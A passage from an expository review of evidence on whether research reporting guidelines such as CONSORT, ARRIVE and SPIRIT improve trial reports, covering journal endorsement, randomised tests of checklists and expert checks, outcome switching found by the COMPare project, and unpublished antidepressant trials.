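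### Endorsing and non-endorsing journals

Researchers have compared trial reports in journals that endorse CONSORT with reports in journals that do not, to find out whether endorsement contributed to the improvement. Plint and colleagues published the first systematic review of these comparisons in 2006. They found only eight studies, most with weak methods. Reports in endorsing journals more often described sequence generation and allocation concealment. The differences were smaller for participant flow and blinding.

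Six years later, *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, a Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), updated this work. The reviewers found 50 evaluations of the 1996 or 2001 versions of the checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Most evaluations were small, with a median of 123 trials from six journals, and 41 dealt with a single medical field, such as urology or anaesthesiology.

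Twenty-nine evaluations allowed a comparison of endorsing and non-endorsing journals. The reviewers looked at 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four more detailed items on blinding, and a total score. Reporting was better in the endorsing journals for 25 of the 27, and for five of these the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. Four of the five are individual items:

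| Item | Relative risk (99% confidence interval) | Evaluations | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 16 | 2,396 |
| Sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 11 | 1,843 |
| Sequence generation | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 14 | 2,231 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 5 | 513 |

The fifth was the total score, which was higher in endorsing journals by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

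A relative risk of 1.81 means that an adequate description of concealment was 81% more common in the endorsing journals. About 22 of every 100 reports in non-endorsing journals had one, which implies about 40 of every 100 in endorsing journals, with a confidence interval from about 28 to 57. A simple count of the trials gives 45% for endorsing journals. The two estimates differ because the reviewers calculated a ratio within each evaluation before combining them. By either estimate, more than half of the reports in endorsing journals did not describe concealment adequately.

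The description of the treatments (relative risk 1.00) and the eligibility criteria for participants (0.95) were the only two outcomes that did not favour endorsement. Authors have reason to describe both anyway, since an article about a treatment hardly makes sense without them. The largest differences were in technical details that authors can leave out without making the article look incomplete, which is where one would expect a checklist to help most.

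Endorsement may still have made a difference to the 22 outcomes without a significant result. The reviewers typically had only six evaluations per outcome, so they could easily have missed moderate effects. They also used 99% confidence intervals, which are wider than the usual 95% ones. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* (Turner, Moher and colleagues, 2011), a conference abstract on an earlier version of the review, used 95% intervals and counted seven significant differences.

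However, the result for scientific background disappeared when the reviewers excluded evaluations that did not strictly meet their definition of endorsement. The results for concealment also varied between evaluations much more than chance would explain, so 1.81 is an average of effects that probably differed a great deal between fields and journals.

### Did endorsement cause the difference?

None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals decided for themselves whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may have had more staff, stricter statistical reviewers or better submissions. Such journals would probably publish more complete reports even without a checklist. Only four of the 53 publications in the Cochrane review reported adjusting for such confounding factors.

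The reviewers chose the wider intervals after they had started work, partly because they could not adjust for these differences. That was cautious, but a wider interval only allows for more chance variation and does not correct an estimate that a confounding factor has shifted.

In 2001 Moher and colleagues compared reports in the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, which had adopted CONSORT, with reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had not. Reports in the three adopting journals were more complete. But because the *New England Journal* was the only non-adopting journal, any peculiarity of its house style or editing would look like an effect of CONSORT.

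Comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT removes many of the fixed differences between journals. Eleven evaluations in the Cochrane review made this comparison, but 15 of the 27 outcomes had fewer than five evaluations to combine. Reporting was also improving generally, so a journal that endorsed CONSORT in 2001 would probably have published better reports in 2006 than in 1996 anyway. Data on how non-endorsing journals changed over the same years would have helped to separate the effect of endorsement from this general improvement, but the reviewers found too little to combine.

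Two later studies tried to adjust for other factors. One of them, *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, covers 177 trials involving people with stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain). The mean score on a shortened CONSORT checklist rose from 4.9 for trials published in 1997–2000 to 6.8 for those from 2010–2016. After adjustment for other factors, trials still tended to score higher if the journal endorsed CONSORT when it published them, or if it had a higher impact factor. The association with impact factor suggests that well-known journals differed from others in more than their attitude to CONSORT.

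In *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* (2024), Talukdar, Chu and colleagues examined 55 trials of a type of dietary fibre. Reports published up to 2009 included an average of 12.3 of 36 items, compared with 20.8 in those published from 2010 onwards. The researchers attribute the improvement to CONSORT, which they say was created in 2010. But CONSORT was revised for the second time that year, so the "before" group could include reports written when earlier versions were available. After adjustment, articles in endorsing journals reported 9% more items than those in other journals, with a confidence interval from 6% fewer to 26% more. The interval includes both no benefit and a worthwhile one, so this result doesn't contradict the stroke study. The researchers recorded endorsement as of 2022, by which time some journals may have changed their policy.

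These comparisons could understate what a checklist can do. Endorsing CONSORT often meant little more than adding a sentence to the instructions to authors, and authors publishing in journals that had not endorsed it were free to use it too. When the Cochrane reviewers could not tell whether a journal had endorsed CONSORT by a given date, they sometimes counted it as an endorser, which would tend to shrink the difference between the two groups of journals. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024) found that, of the 90 journals in its sample that were listed as endorsers on CONSORT's website, 17 did not mention CONSORT in their instructions to authors.

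The people who assessed CONSORT's effect also had a stake in the result. Three of the Cochrane review's authors, Douglas Altman, David Moher and Kenneth Schulz, made up the CONSORT group's executive and had led its work from the beginning. A fourth, Larissa Shamseer, was on its research staff. They disclosed these roles in the shorter version of the review, and they reported the unfavourable results and the weaknesses of the evidence in detail. The full review's abstract concludes that endorsement "may beneficially influence" completeness, which the evidence supports, but its summary for lay readers goes beyond the evidence in stating that CONSORT "beneficially influences" the quality of reporting.

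### STROBE and other guidelines

There is less evidence about guidelines other than CONSORT. Stevens and colleagues reviewed studies of nine such guidelines to see whether reports were more complete in journals that endorsed them. According to Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, the results were inconclusive, which leaves open whether those guidelines work as well as CONSORT, better or not at all.

Agha and colleagues examined what happened when authors were required, not just encouraged, to comply with STROBE, CONSORT and PRISMA (the guideline for systematic reviews). Compliance with all three rose over the three years of the study, but a rise after a new policy is weak evidence that the policy caused it.

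Suppose, for example, that observational studies in a journal report 40% of STROBE items in 2003, that the figure rises by two percentage points every year until 2010, and that the guideline has no effect. The average is 43% for 2003–2006 and 51% for 2007–2010. A researcher who compares the two periods will find an improvement of eight points after STROBE's publication in 2007, all of it due to the existing trend.

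An interrupted time series is designed to avoid this mistake. Researchers measure completeness at many points, estimate the trend before the guideline appeared, and test whether the level jumped or the trend became steeper afterwards. In the example, they would find neither. The method needs enough early measurements to establish the trend, and its results can still be misleading if something else changed at the same time, such as the journal's editor. But it gives much better evidence about STROBE's effect than comparing one average from before 2007 with one from after.

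Results for other guidelines are similar to those for CONSORT. Smidt and colleagues found that reports of diagnostic tests improved somewhat after STARD, the guideline for such studies, was published, most noticeably in journals that had adopted it. Speich and colleagues found that trial protocols followed SPIRIT more closely in 2016 than in 2012, though adherence was still modest.

### How much could endorsement explain?

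Suppose, generously, that endorsement caused the whole difference in the reporting of allocation concealment in the Cochrane review. If no journal endorsed CONSORT, about 22% of reports would describe concealment adequately. If journals publishing half of all trials endorsed it, 40% of the reports in those journals would do so, and 31% of reports overall. Half is a reasonable assumption for illustration, since Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert found that 51% of 559 biomedical journals mentioned CONSORT in their instructions to authors.

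Endorsement would then have added nine percentage points. That is close to the improvements researchers have observed, such as the seven-point rise between 2000 and 2006 and the 11-point fall in "unclear" ratings between trials published by 1995 and those published from 2010. Better training or stricter reviewers could have produced the same rise, so the similarity does not show that endorsement was responsible. Even if entirely real, an effect of this size would be too small to fix the problem. If every journal endorsed CONSORT with the same result, 60% of reports would still not adequately describe how the investigators concealed the next assignment.

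## Which uses of a checklist improved reports in randomised trials?

Besides endorsing a guideline, journals can make authors fill in the checklist, give them a version tailored to their study, remind peer reviewers to look for certain items, or have someone compare the manuscript with the list. Researchers have tested all of these in randomised trials, which avoid the main weakness of comparing endorsing with non-endorsing journals. The clearest improvement at a working journal came when an expert read the manuscript and told the authors what was missing. Milder measures either made little difference or were tested in trials too small to tell.

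### Asking authors for a checklist

The largest experiment, IICARus, used ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), a 2010 guideline for animal research. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) describe how the journal *PLOS ONE* randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015. Half went through the usual process. The journal emailed authors in the other half, telling them to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page where they had addressed each item before their manuscript could proceed. If they did not, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript through anyway. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment, and nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

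*PLOS ONE* accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, which must be a slip.) Trained assessors who did not know which group each paper was in scored it against the guideline's 38 subitems. No paper complied with all of them. The median paper covered 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one subitem.

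Only one subitem clearly improved, the description of the animals' living conditions, such as food, temperature and lighting. It was adequate in 52% of papers in the control group and 74% in the checklist group. These details help others repeat the experiment, but the items most relevant to bias changed less. About 19% of papers in each group reported whether the people assessing the outcomes knew which animals had received the treatment.

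IICARus could have missed moderate improvements. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in compliance with a single subitem, and they corrected their results for testing 38 subitems. In an exploratory analysis, 29% of control papers and 42% of checklist papers stated whether the investigators had assigned animals at random. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only one examined, but it was one of many, and the researchers did not test it statistically. The main outcome, full compliance, was also very demanding, since a paper that missed one subitem counted the same as a paper that missed 30. The trial is therefore strong evidence that requesting a checklist does not produce complete reports, but weaker evidence that the request has no effect.

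### Tailored checklists and writing templates

Some authors may ignore a checklist because it is hard to apply to their study. CONSORT has extensions for particular designs, such as trials that randomise whole clinics, and for particular treatments, such as acupuncture, so an author may have to combine three lists. WebCONSORT, an online tool, combines them automatically.

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) tested the WebCONSORT tool at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Editors sent authors a link to the study's website when requesting revisions. Half the authors then received a customised checklist and a flow diagram, and were supposed to submit both with the revised manuscript. The other half received only the flow diagram. The researchers scored the revised manuscripts on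 ten important and often neglected CONSORT items, plus five for each relevant extension. On average, manuscripts in the WebCONSORT group reported 51% of these items and those in the control group 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10).

Authors in the trial also often misidentified their type of study, which limits the usefulness of a tailored checklist. Of the 324 manuscripts that authors registered, the researchers excluded 127, mostly because they were not reports of randomised trials. For almost a quarter of the remaining 197, authors chose the wrong extension or overlooked one they needed.

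Authors also received the tool late, after they had finished the manuscript and probably wanted to change as little as possible. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, tested prompts at the writing stage. They gave 41 master's and doctoral students four hours to write a methods section, each from the protocol of a different real trial. The section had six parts, and each student had the writing aid, COBWEB, for three of them, chosen at random. COBWEB showed the CONSORT item, a list of the details to include and an example of good reporting. The other three parts had only an empty text box.

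Text that students wrote with the COBWEB tool scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 5.0 for text written without it (difference 2.1 points, confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7). Most of the gain came from a few parts of the text, such as the description of the trial design, which scored 8.1 with the tool and 2.7 without it. Descriptions of blinding and outcomes showed no clear difference. Text written with the tool also scored 1.7 points higher than the published articles on the same trials, although the assessors knew which text came from the articles.

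This is good evidence that people write more complete reports with specific prompts in front of them, but the conditions favoured the tool. The students worked under supervision, whereas researchers working alone can stop using the tool. The assessors also looked for keywords closely related to the prompts, and the tool was compared with no guidance.

In a similar test without randomisation, *Enhancing reporting through structure* (Blanco, Donadio and Cadellans-Arróniz, 2024) compared trial protocols written by two successive years of physiotherapy students in Barcelona. The later group received a template whose subheadings were items from SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols. Their protocols adequately reported an average of 8.2 of ten selected items, compared with 6.4 for the earlier group. There were only 17 protocols from each year, and the later group may simply have been better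 students.

Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tested writing templates in a randomised trial called GRReaT, reported in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*. They recruited 130 authors who were about to write up a health study. Half received a Word template that incorporated the right guideline, with links to explanations and examples. The other half received a recommendation of which guideline to use. Reporting experts offered to check everyone's finished manuscript for free, but only 37 authors returned one that could be analysed. This was a dropout rate of 72%, compared with the 30% the researchers had expected.

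The returned manuscripts fully reported 57% of items in the template group and 50% in the control group, a difference of 7 percentage points with a confidence interval from −5 to 18. As in the invented back-pain trial, participants dropped out of GRReaT, which removed some of the protection of randomisation. The authors who finished may have been unusually diligent, perhaps more so in one group than the other.

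### Reminding peer reviewers

Asking peer reviewers to check reporting takes a journal almost no extra effort, because they already read the manuscript. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested this at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* by suggesting checklists to clinical reviewers. A systematic review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined this trial with a later one by the same team, covering 152 manuscripts in total. Manuscript quality was 0.19 standard deviations higher with a checklist, but the confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so checklists could have lowered quality slightly or improved it by a fairly large amount.

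*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two more recent trials that give a much clearer answer. In both, journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten important and poorly reported items, with a short description of each, and told them to check for these items and ask authors to add any that were missing. CONSORT-PR covered trial reports at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, and SPIRIT-PR covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. The researchers then scored the published articles without knowing which reviewers had received the email.

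In CONSORT-PR, the 122 articles in the reminder group adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% for the 121 controls, a difference of 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to 8.0). In SPIRIT-PR, the 178 protocols scored 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without it (interval for the difference −5.2 to 6.3). Protocols scored below 50% with or without the reminder, so high initial scores cannot explain the lack of an effect there.

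Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are busy and unpaid, may not have wanted another task. They also tend to be researchers in the same field as the authors, and may know no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do. Some may have missed the email, which was separate from the journal's usual instructions. Reviewers may also have asked for missing details that the authors then did not supply. The published articles alone cannot show which of these happened.

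Ordinary peer reviewers overlook a great deal of inadequate reporting. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019), 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial manuscript received online training and a checking tool, COBPeer. Each checked whether one manuscript adequately reported eight areas of CONSORT and whether its primary outcome differed from the registered one. The study compared both their verdicts and the comments of the journal's original reviewers with the judgement of pairs of experienced systematic reviewers.

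| | Early-career researchers with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, out of 421 | 352 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 650 adequate areas | 241 | 131 |
| Areas judged correctly per manuscript, out of 9 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The usual reviewers missed four-fifths of the problems. When they raised a concern about one of the nine areas, they were right 38% of the time. That is no better than picking areas at random, since 39% of all areas had a problem. But nobody had asked them to examine these areas, and they also had to review the rest of the manuscript.

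The novices using COBPeer found most of the problems, but about four in ten of their criticisms were mistaken. They did very well on trial registration, which is easy to verify. They objected to the reporting of harms in almost every manuscript, including 44 of the 48 in which the experts considered it adequate. Authors who received these criticisms would waste time looking for omissions that did not exist. Chauvin and colleagues did not send the criticisms to authors, so they could not measure whether the manuscripts would have improved. They call for a randomised trial to find out.

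### Having an expert check the text

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, went further by sending authors specific requests. Their trial included 24 manuscripts that *BMJ Open* had sent for peer review. All the authors, including those in the control group, had already submitted a completed CONSORT checklist, as the checklist group in IICARus was asked to do. The trial therefore tested what an expert check adds to a completed checklist.

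David Blanco, a PhD student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, checked 12 of the manuscripts for eight items that matter for judging bias. He used the authors' checklists to find the relevant passages. In a report, he listed each problem, explained what to add and quoted an example of good reporting. If authors had written only that their trial was double-blind, for instance, he asked them to specify who was blinded. The editor sent this report to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

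Before peer review, the manuscripts adequately reported about 4.6 of the eight items on average, even though every author had filled in a checklist. After one round of revision, the average was 7.0 in the group with the expert check and 5.7 in the control group, as scored by two assessors who did not know which group each manuscript was in. Adjusted for the initial scores, the difference between the groups was 1.43 items, with an interval from 0.31 to 2.58. The largest differences were in the descriptions of outcomes, allocation concealment and blinding, and in the reporting of results.

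That estimate depends partly on how the researchers scored six manuscripts, three in each group, that the journal rejected after review. These had no revised version to score, so the researchers gave each a final score of eight minus its initial score. They reasoned that rejecting a badly reported trial is a success for the journal. But under this rule, a manuscript with two adequate items received a final score of six even though no one had improved it.

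Among the 18 manuscripts that were revised, eight of nine improved with the expert check, and six reached full marks. In the control group, three of nine improved, by one or two items each. The adjusted difference was 1.75 items (interval 0.80 to 2.75). The researchers also calculated a worst case, in which the six rejected manuscripts would have stayed the same with the expert check and reached full marks without it. The benefit then disappears (0.03 items, interval −1.45 to 1.63). This case is very unlikely, since no control manuscript reached full marks through revision, but it shows how much six missing results can affect a trial of 24.

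An earlier trial of expert checking, reported by Cobo's team in 2011, had less impressive results. In that trial, a statistician at *Medicina Clínica* reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues count it among the trials that showed a strong improvement, but Blanco and colleagues call the effect slightly positive and smaller than expected. Blanco and colleagues' description is probably the better one, because Cobo co-wrote their *BMJ Open* paper.

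### *Nature*'s mandatory checklist

From May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising their manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares articles from before and after the change with articles on similar topics in other publishers' journals. The main outcome was whether reports of animal experiments covered randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation and the exclusion of animals from the analysis.

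None of 203 articles in the *Nature* journals covered all four before the change, compared with 31 of 189 (16%) afterwards. In the other journals, one of 164 articles did so before and one of 189 afterwards. The comparison group makes a general trend in science an unlikely explanation, an advantage over most before-and-after studies of CONSORT. But the journals were not randomly assigned, and the *Nature* journals may have differed from the others in ways that affected how their reporting changed.

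Individual items improved far more than the figure of 16% suggests. The share of articles that addressed blinding rose from about 6% to 63%, and the share that addressed sample size calculations rose from about 4% to 64%. However, authors could comply by stating that they had *not* taken a precaution, and most of those who complied did so this way. After the change, 23% of articles reported using blinding and about 40% reported not using it, while 15% reported a sample size calculation and about half reported not doing one. Readers were better informed, but many of the experiments still lacked basic protection against bias.

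*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, another study of *Nature*'s policy, points out that authors revising a paper can no longer add blinding to a finished experiment, but that researchers could consult the checklist online while designing their experiments. It also found that around half of the articles it examined from 2013 and 2015 did not give exact sample sizes for all their data, an omission that authors could easily have corrected.

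*Nature*'s policy seems to have achieved much more than the request that *PLOS ONE* sent to authors. The difference in study design may explain some of this, but the policies also differed. *Nature*'s checklist had about ten items and required authors to state whether they had taken each of the main precautions. The journals also worked hard to get authors to complete it, and authors who are revising a paper for *Nature* have a strong incentive to comply.

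### Null and imprecise results

Most of the randomised trials found no statistically significant benefit, but only some of their confidence intervals rule out a large one. The table converts the results to percentage points of the items that each trial scored. The COBWEB row is in hundredths of a weighted score, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. The table omits IICARus because Hair and colleagues gave no interval for the average share of subitems reported.

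| Trial | Measure tested | Manuscripts analysed | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-PR | Reminder to reviewers | 178 | 0.5 (−5 to 6) |
| CONSORT-PR | Reminder to reviewers | 243 | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| WebCONSORT | Tailored checklist | 197 | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| GRReaT | Writing template | 37 | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| *BMJ Open* | Expert check | 24 | 18 (4 to 32) |
| COBWEB | Writing aid for students | 41 | 21 (15 to 27) |

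The two reminder trials found no clear improvement. A reminder might add a few points, but gains above 8 points (less than one item in ten) are hard to reconcile with the data. WebCONSORT was designed to detect a gain of 15 points. Its interval excludes a gain that large, although a gain of 5 or even 10 remains possible.

GRReaT's interval, by contrast, includes a small harm, no effect, and a benefit as large as the estimate for the expert check, so citing it as evidence that templates do not work is a misreading. The title of Struthers and colleagues' paper accurately states only that there is no reliable evidence of an improvement.

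### Does checking explain the difference?

A popular explanation for these results is that a checklist helps only if someone compares it with the text. Struthers and colleagues similarly distinguish passive measures, such as asking people to use a guideline, from active ones that give authors extra review and feedback. The *BMJ Open* trial supports this explanation most directly, because both groups had completed a checklist but only one had it checked. Barnes and colleagues also cite an interrupted time series in which the reporting of abstracts improved immediately after journals began actively enforcing the CONSORT guideline for abstracts.

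The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the contrast between 18 points and 3 suggests. The *BMJ Open* estimate is imprecise, and its range overlaps the upper part of the range for CONSORT-PR. If the two scales are comparable, the expert check added about 15 points more than the reminder, with an interval from roughly zero to 30. The expert check therefore probably helped more, but the difference could be small.

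The *BMJ Open* trial was also narrow. One person did all the checking, at one journal, and the assessors scored only the eight items he had examined. A less knowledgeable or persistent checker might have achieved less. Most of the manuscripts described trials of non-drug treatments, and the results could differ at a specialist journal or with a guideline that authors know less well.

If the benefit is real, it may have come from the detailed instructions authors received rather than from the checking itself. Authors in the *BMJ Open* trial received precise instructions with sample wording, in a letter from the editor who would decide whether to publish their article. The same check might have achieved little if Blanco had told them only that item 9 was incomplete. COBWEB also suggests that instructions matter, because the students received prompts and examples, and nobody checked their text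 before it was scored. Reports may improve when authors learn exactly what to write, either while drafting or when they cannot ignore the request. A trial could test this by comparing a bare list of missing items with detailed requests.

### The cost of checking

Blanco took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check eight items. When IICARus began, *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 articles on animal research a year. Checking them all at that speed would take about 7,250 hours a year, or the working time of about four people, not counting the manuscripts the journal reviewed and then rejected.

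*A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence* (Blanco, Hren and colleagues, 2019) asked 24 editors to rate nine measures. The editors considered checks by a trained colleague the most effective, but expected difficulty finding the staff and money for them. They thought peer reviewers should concentrate on a study's importance and novelty. Eleven of the 19 journals in the survey required a completed checklist, but only one of those had a trained editor assess the reporting before the first decision. The sample was small, and such checks may be even rarer elsewhere because the researchers deliberately chose editors who knew the subject.

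Software could reduce the work of checking reports. The survey was going to ask about StatReviewer, an automated checking tool, but the researchers dropped the question because the editors who tested the questionnaire had not heard of it. Language models are now the obvious candidates, and they take minutes at most to do work that took Blanco an hour and a half. But their accuracy is uncertain, and different models can score the same reports very differently. At the error rate that Srinivasan and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini, a check of eight items would contain one or two wrong judgements, though newer models may well do better.

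Srinivasan and colleagues tested only how well a model judges published articles, which is the same kind of evidence the COBPeer study provides about junior researchers. An editor also needs to know whether authors act on a model's comments and how much time they lose to false alarms. Repeating the *BMJ Open* trial with a model in Blanco's place would measure both. Using a model would also make it easy to include several hundred manuscripts instead of 24.

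## What can a fully reported study still hide?

Someone who checks a manuscript against CONSORT, as David Blanco did at *BMJ Open*, can notice that the primary outcome is undefined. But they need other documents to find out whether the researchers originally planned a different primary outcome, or ran another trial of the same drug and never published it.

### Undeclared changes to the plan

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review, gives the example of a trial whose registered primary outcome was how well participants could see after six months. In the published article, the primary outcome was the share of participants who became short-sighted within three years. The investigators may have had a good reason for the change, but an article can fully define the new outcome without mentioning the old one.

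Registration and CONSORT's item on changes are together meant to expose such switches, but neither helps much unless someone compares the article with the registered plan.

In the COMPare project at Oxford, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals, all listed by the CONSORT group as endorsers. For each trial they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if no such protocol was public. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome. If the trialists had openly declared a change to an outcome, the team counted it as correctly reported.

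Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Authors correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes, reported four but not as primary, and left out 19. They reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 unplanned ones without saying so, an average of more than five per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

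| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The figure of 58 out of 67 makes the reporting look worse than it was, because the team sent a letter even if only one secondary outcome was missing. Trials in the *New England Journal* reported nearly all their primary outcomes correctly, yet the journal still received 20 letters. The team also counted each time point as a separate outcome, so it recorded 21 undeclared outcomes for one *BMJ* trial. The trial's investigators complained that this exaggerated the problem. Their objection to the total was reasonable, but reporting a scale at unplanned time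 points does give investigators more results to choose from.

The *New England Journal* rejected every letter from the COMPare team. Its editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and registration. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* told the team that its letters were repetitive and vague. The team then named every misreported outcome in its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either. Both journals said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, yet they printed many unplanned ones.

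*The Lancet* published most of the letters COMPare sent it, after an average delay of five months, but its editors never said whether they agreed. The *BMJ* posted both of its letters online and formally corrected one trial report. *Annals* posted all five online, but its editors cautioned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. They argued that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that registry entries are often vague or outdated.

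The *Annals* editors were right that registries can be unreliable. For one trial, the COMPare team found that two registries and a protocol from the same period each listed different planned outcomes. But the team used registries only when it could find no earlier protocol, and none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one. One of the articles said its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that the protocol was confidential. The journal corrected the statement, and in April 2016 it began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

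Goldacre and colleagues were a party to the dispute they were judging. But they published their coding of every outcome, and the trials' investigators, who had every reason to look for mistakes, found two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies.

A companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), analyses replies from 20 teams of investigators. One team, which had compared drugs for resistant high blood pressure, replied that it had finalised its outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking outcomes by their results. But CONSORT asks authors to declare any important change made after a trial starts, and readers can't judge whether an undeclared change was justified.

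Discrepancies are common outside these five journals too. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. It found no sign of a decline over time. Many of the articles did not record whether authors had disclosed the change, so the share with *undisclosed* changes is probably lower. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, included eight studies that examined how switching outcomes affected the published results. Switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

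Registration works only if it happens before the trial starts, and many of the articles in the 2023 review identified studies that investigators had registered late or not at all. Even a timely entry helps only if someone compares it with the publication. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial in which journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration. Much like the trials of checklist reminders, that trial found no benefit. Another team tested the feasibility of assigning one reviewer specifically to look for discrepancies. Goldacre and colleagues think journals could check for discrepancies faster than their own team did, because an editor can ask the authors about an apparent discrepancy, whereas outsiders have to be certain before they accuse anyone.

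### Trials that nobody published

A checklist for published reports doesn't cover studies that are never published. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the five that turned out well. Each article could satisfy every CONSORT item, and a reader of all five would still be badly misled.

Antidepressants are the best-known measured example. Companies seeking US approval for a drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about all the trials they intend to rely on, and the agency's reviewers assess the results themselves, so its files include trials that never reached a journal. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues used these files in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), which covers 74 trials of 12 drugs.

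| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. The published articles also made the drugs' average effect look about a third larger than it was in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat placebo when Turner and his colleagues combined all the trials, so publication had exaggerated a real benefit. The study could not establish whether companies had withheld trials or journals had rejected them.

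Better reporting might have helped with the 11 trials whose articles were more favorable than the FDA reviewers' assessments. The other 22 had no articles, so readers first needed to know that the trials existed. Readers can now find such trials in a public registry, if investigators register every trial at the start. Even then, a reader who finds a registered trial with no article often learns only that a result may be missing, not what it was.

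### Checklists that do not match the paper

Journals that require a completed checklist often publish it beside the article, where it looks like evidence that the article is complete. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 12 randomly chosen trials from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE*. Six of the trials needed an extension of CONSORT, for instance because they had randomised whole clinics, but none used it. For the other six, the researchers compared the checklist with the article on six items that matter for judging bias. Only one of these six articles fully matched its checklist.

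In one case, the authors had ticked the item on allocation concealment. Their article said that someone had made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and that a card "was picked blindly" for each participant. This does not explain how anyone kept the next assignment secret, or show that the card was drawn before treatment began.

Twelve trials are far too few to estimate how often this happens. The researchers also counted an item as partly inconsistent if the information was merely in a different place from the one the checklist gave, which is a trivial fault. But studies of other checklists have found similar problems:

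- Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli (2024), in *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging*, examined 118 papers that cited CLAIM, a checklist for such research. Only 12 included a completed checklist, and on average the researchers could confirm 81% of the claims in it. Another 70 papers mentioned following CLAIM without providing one.
- Kocak, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2024), in *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics*, sampled 117 papers on extracting measurements from medical scans. Seven included a completed checklist or quality score. The median share of confirmed items was again 81%, and authors who scored the quality of their own work gave themselves more points than independent readers did.
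- Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, found just three checklists among 250 Danish animal studies from 2018. They report that authors had marked important details, such as the animals' health, as missing or "not relevant".

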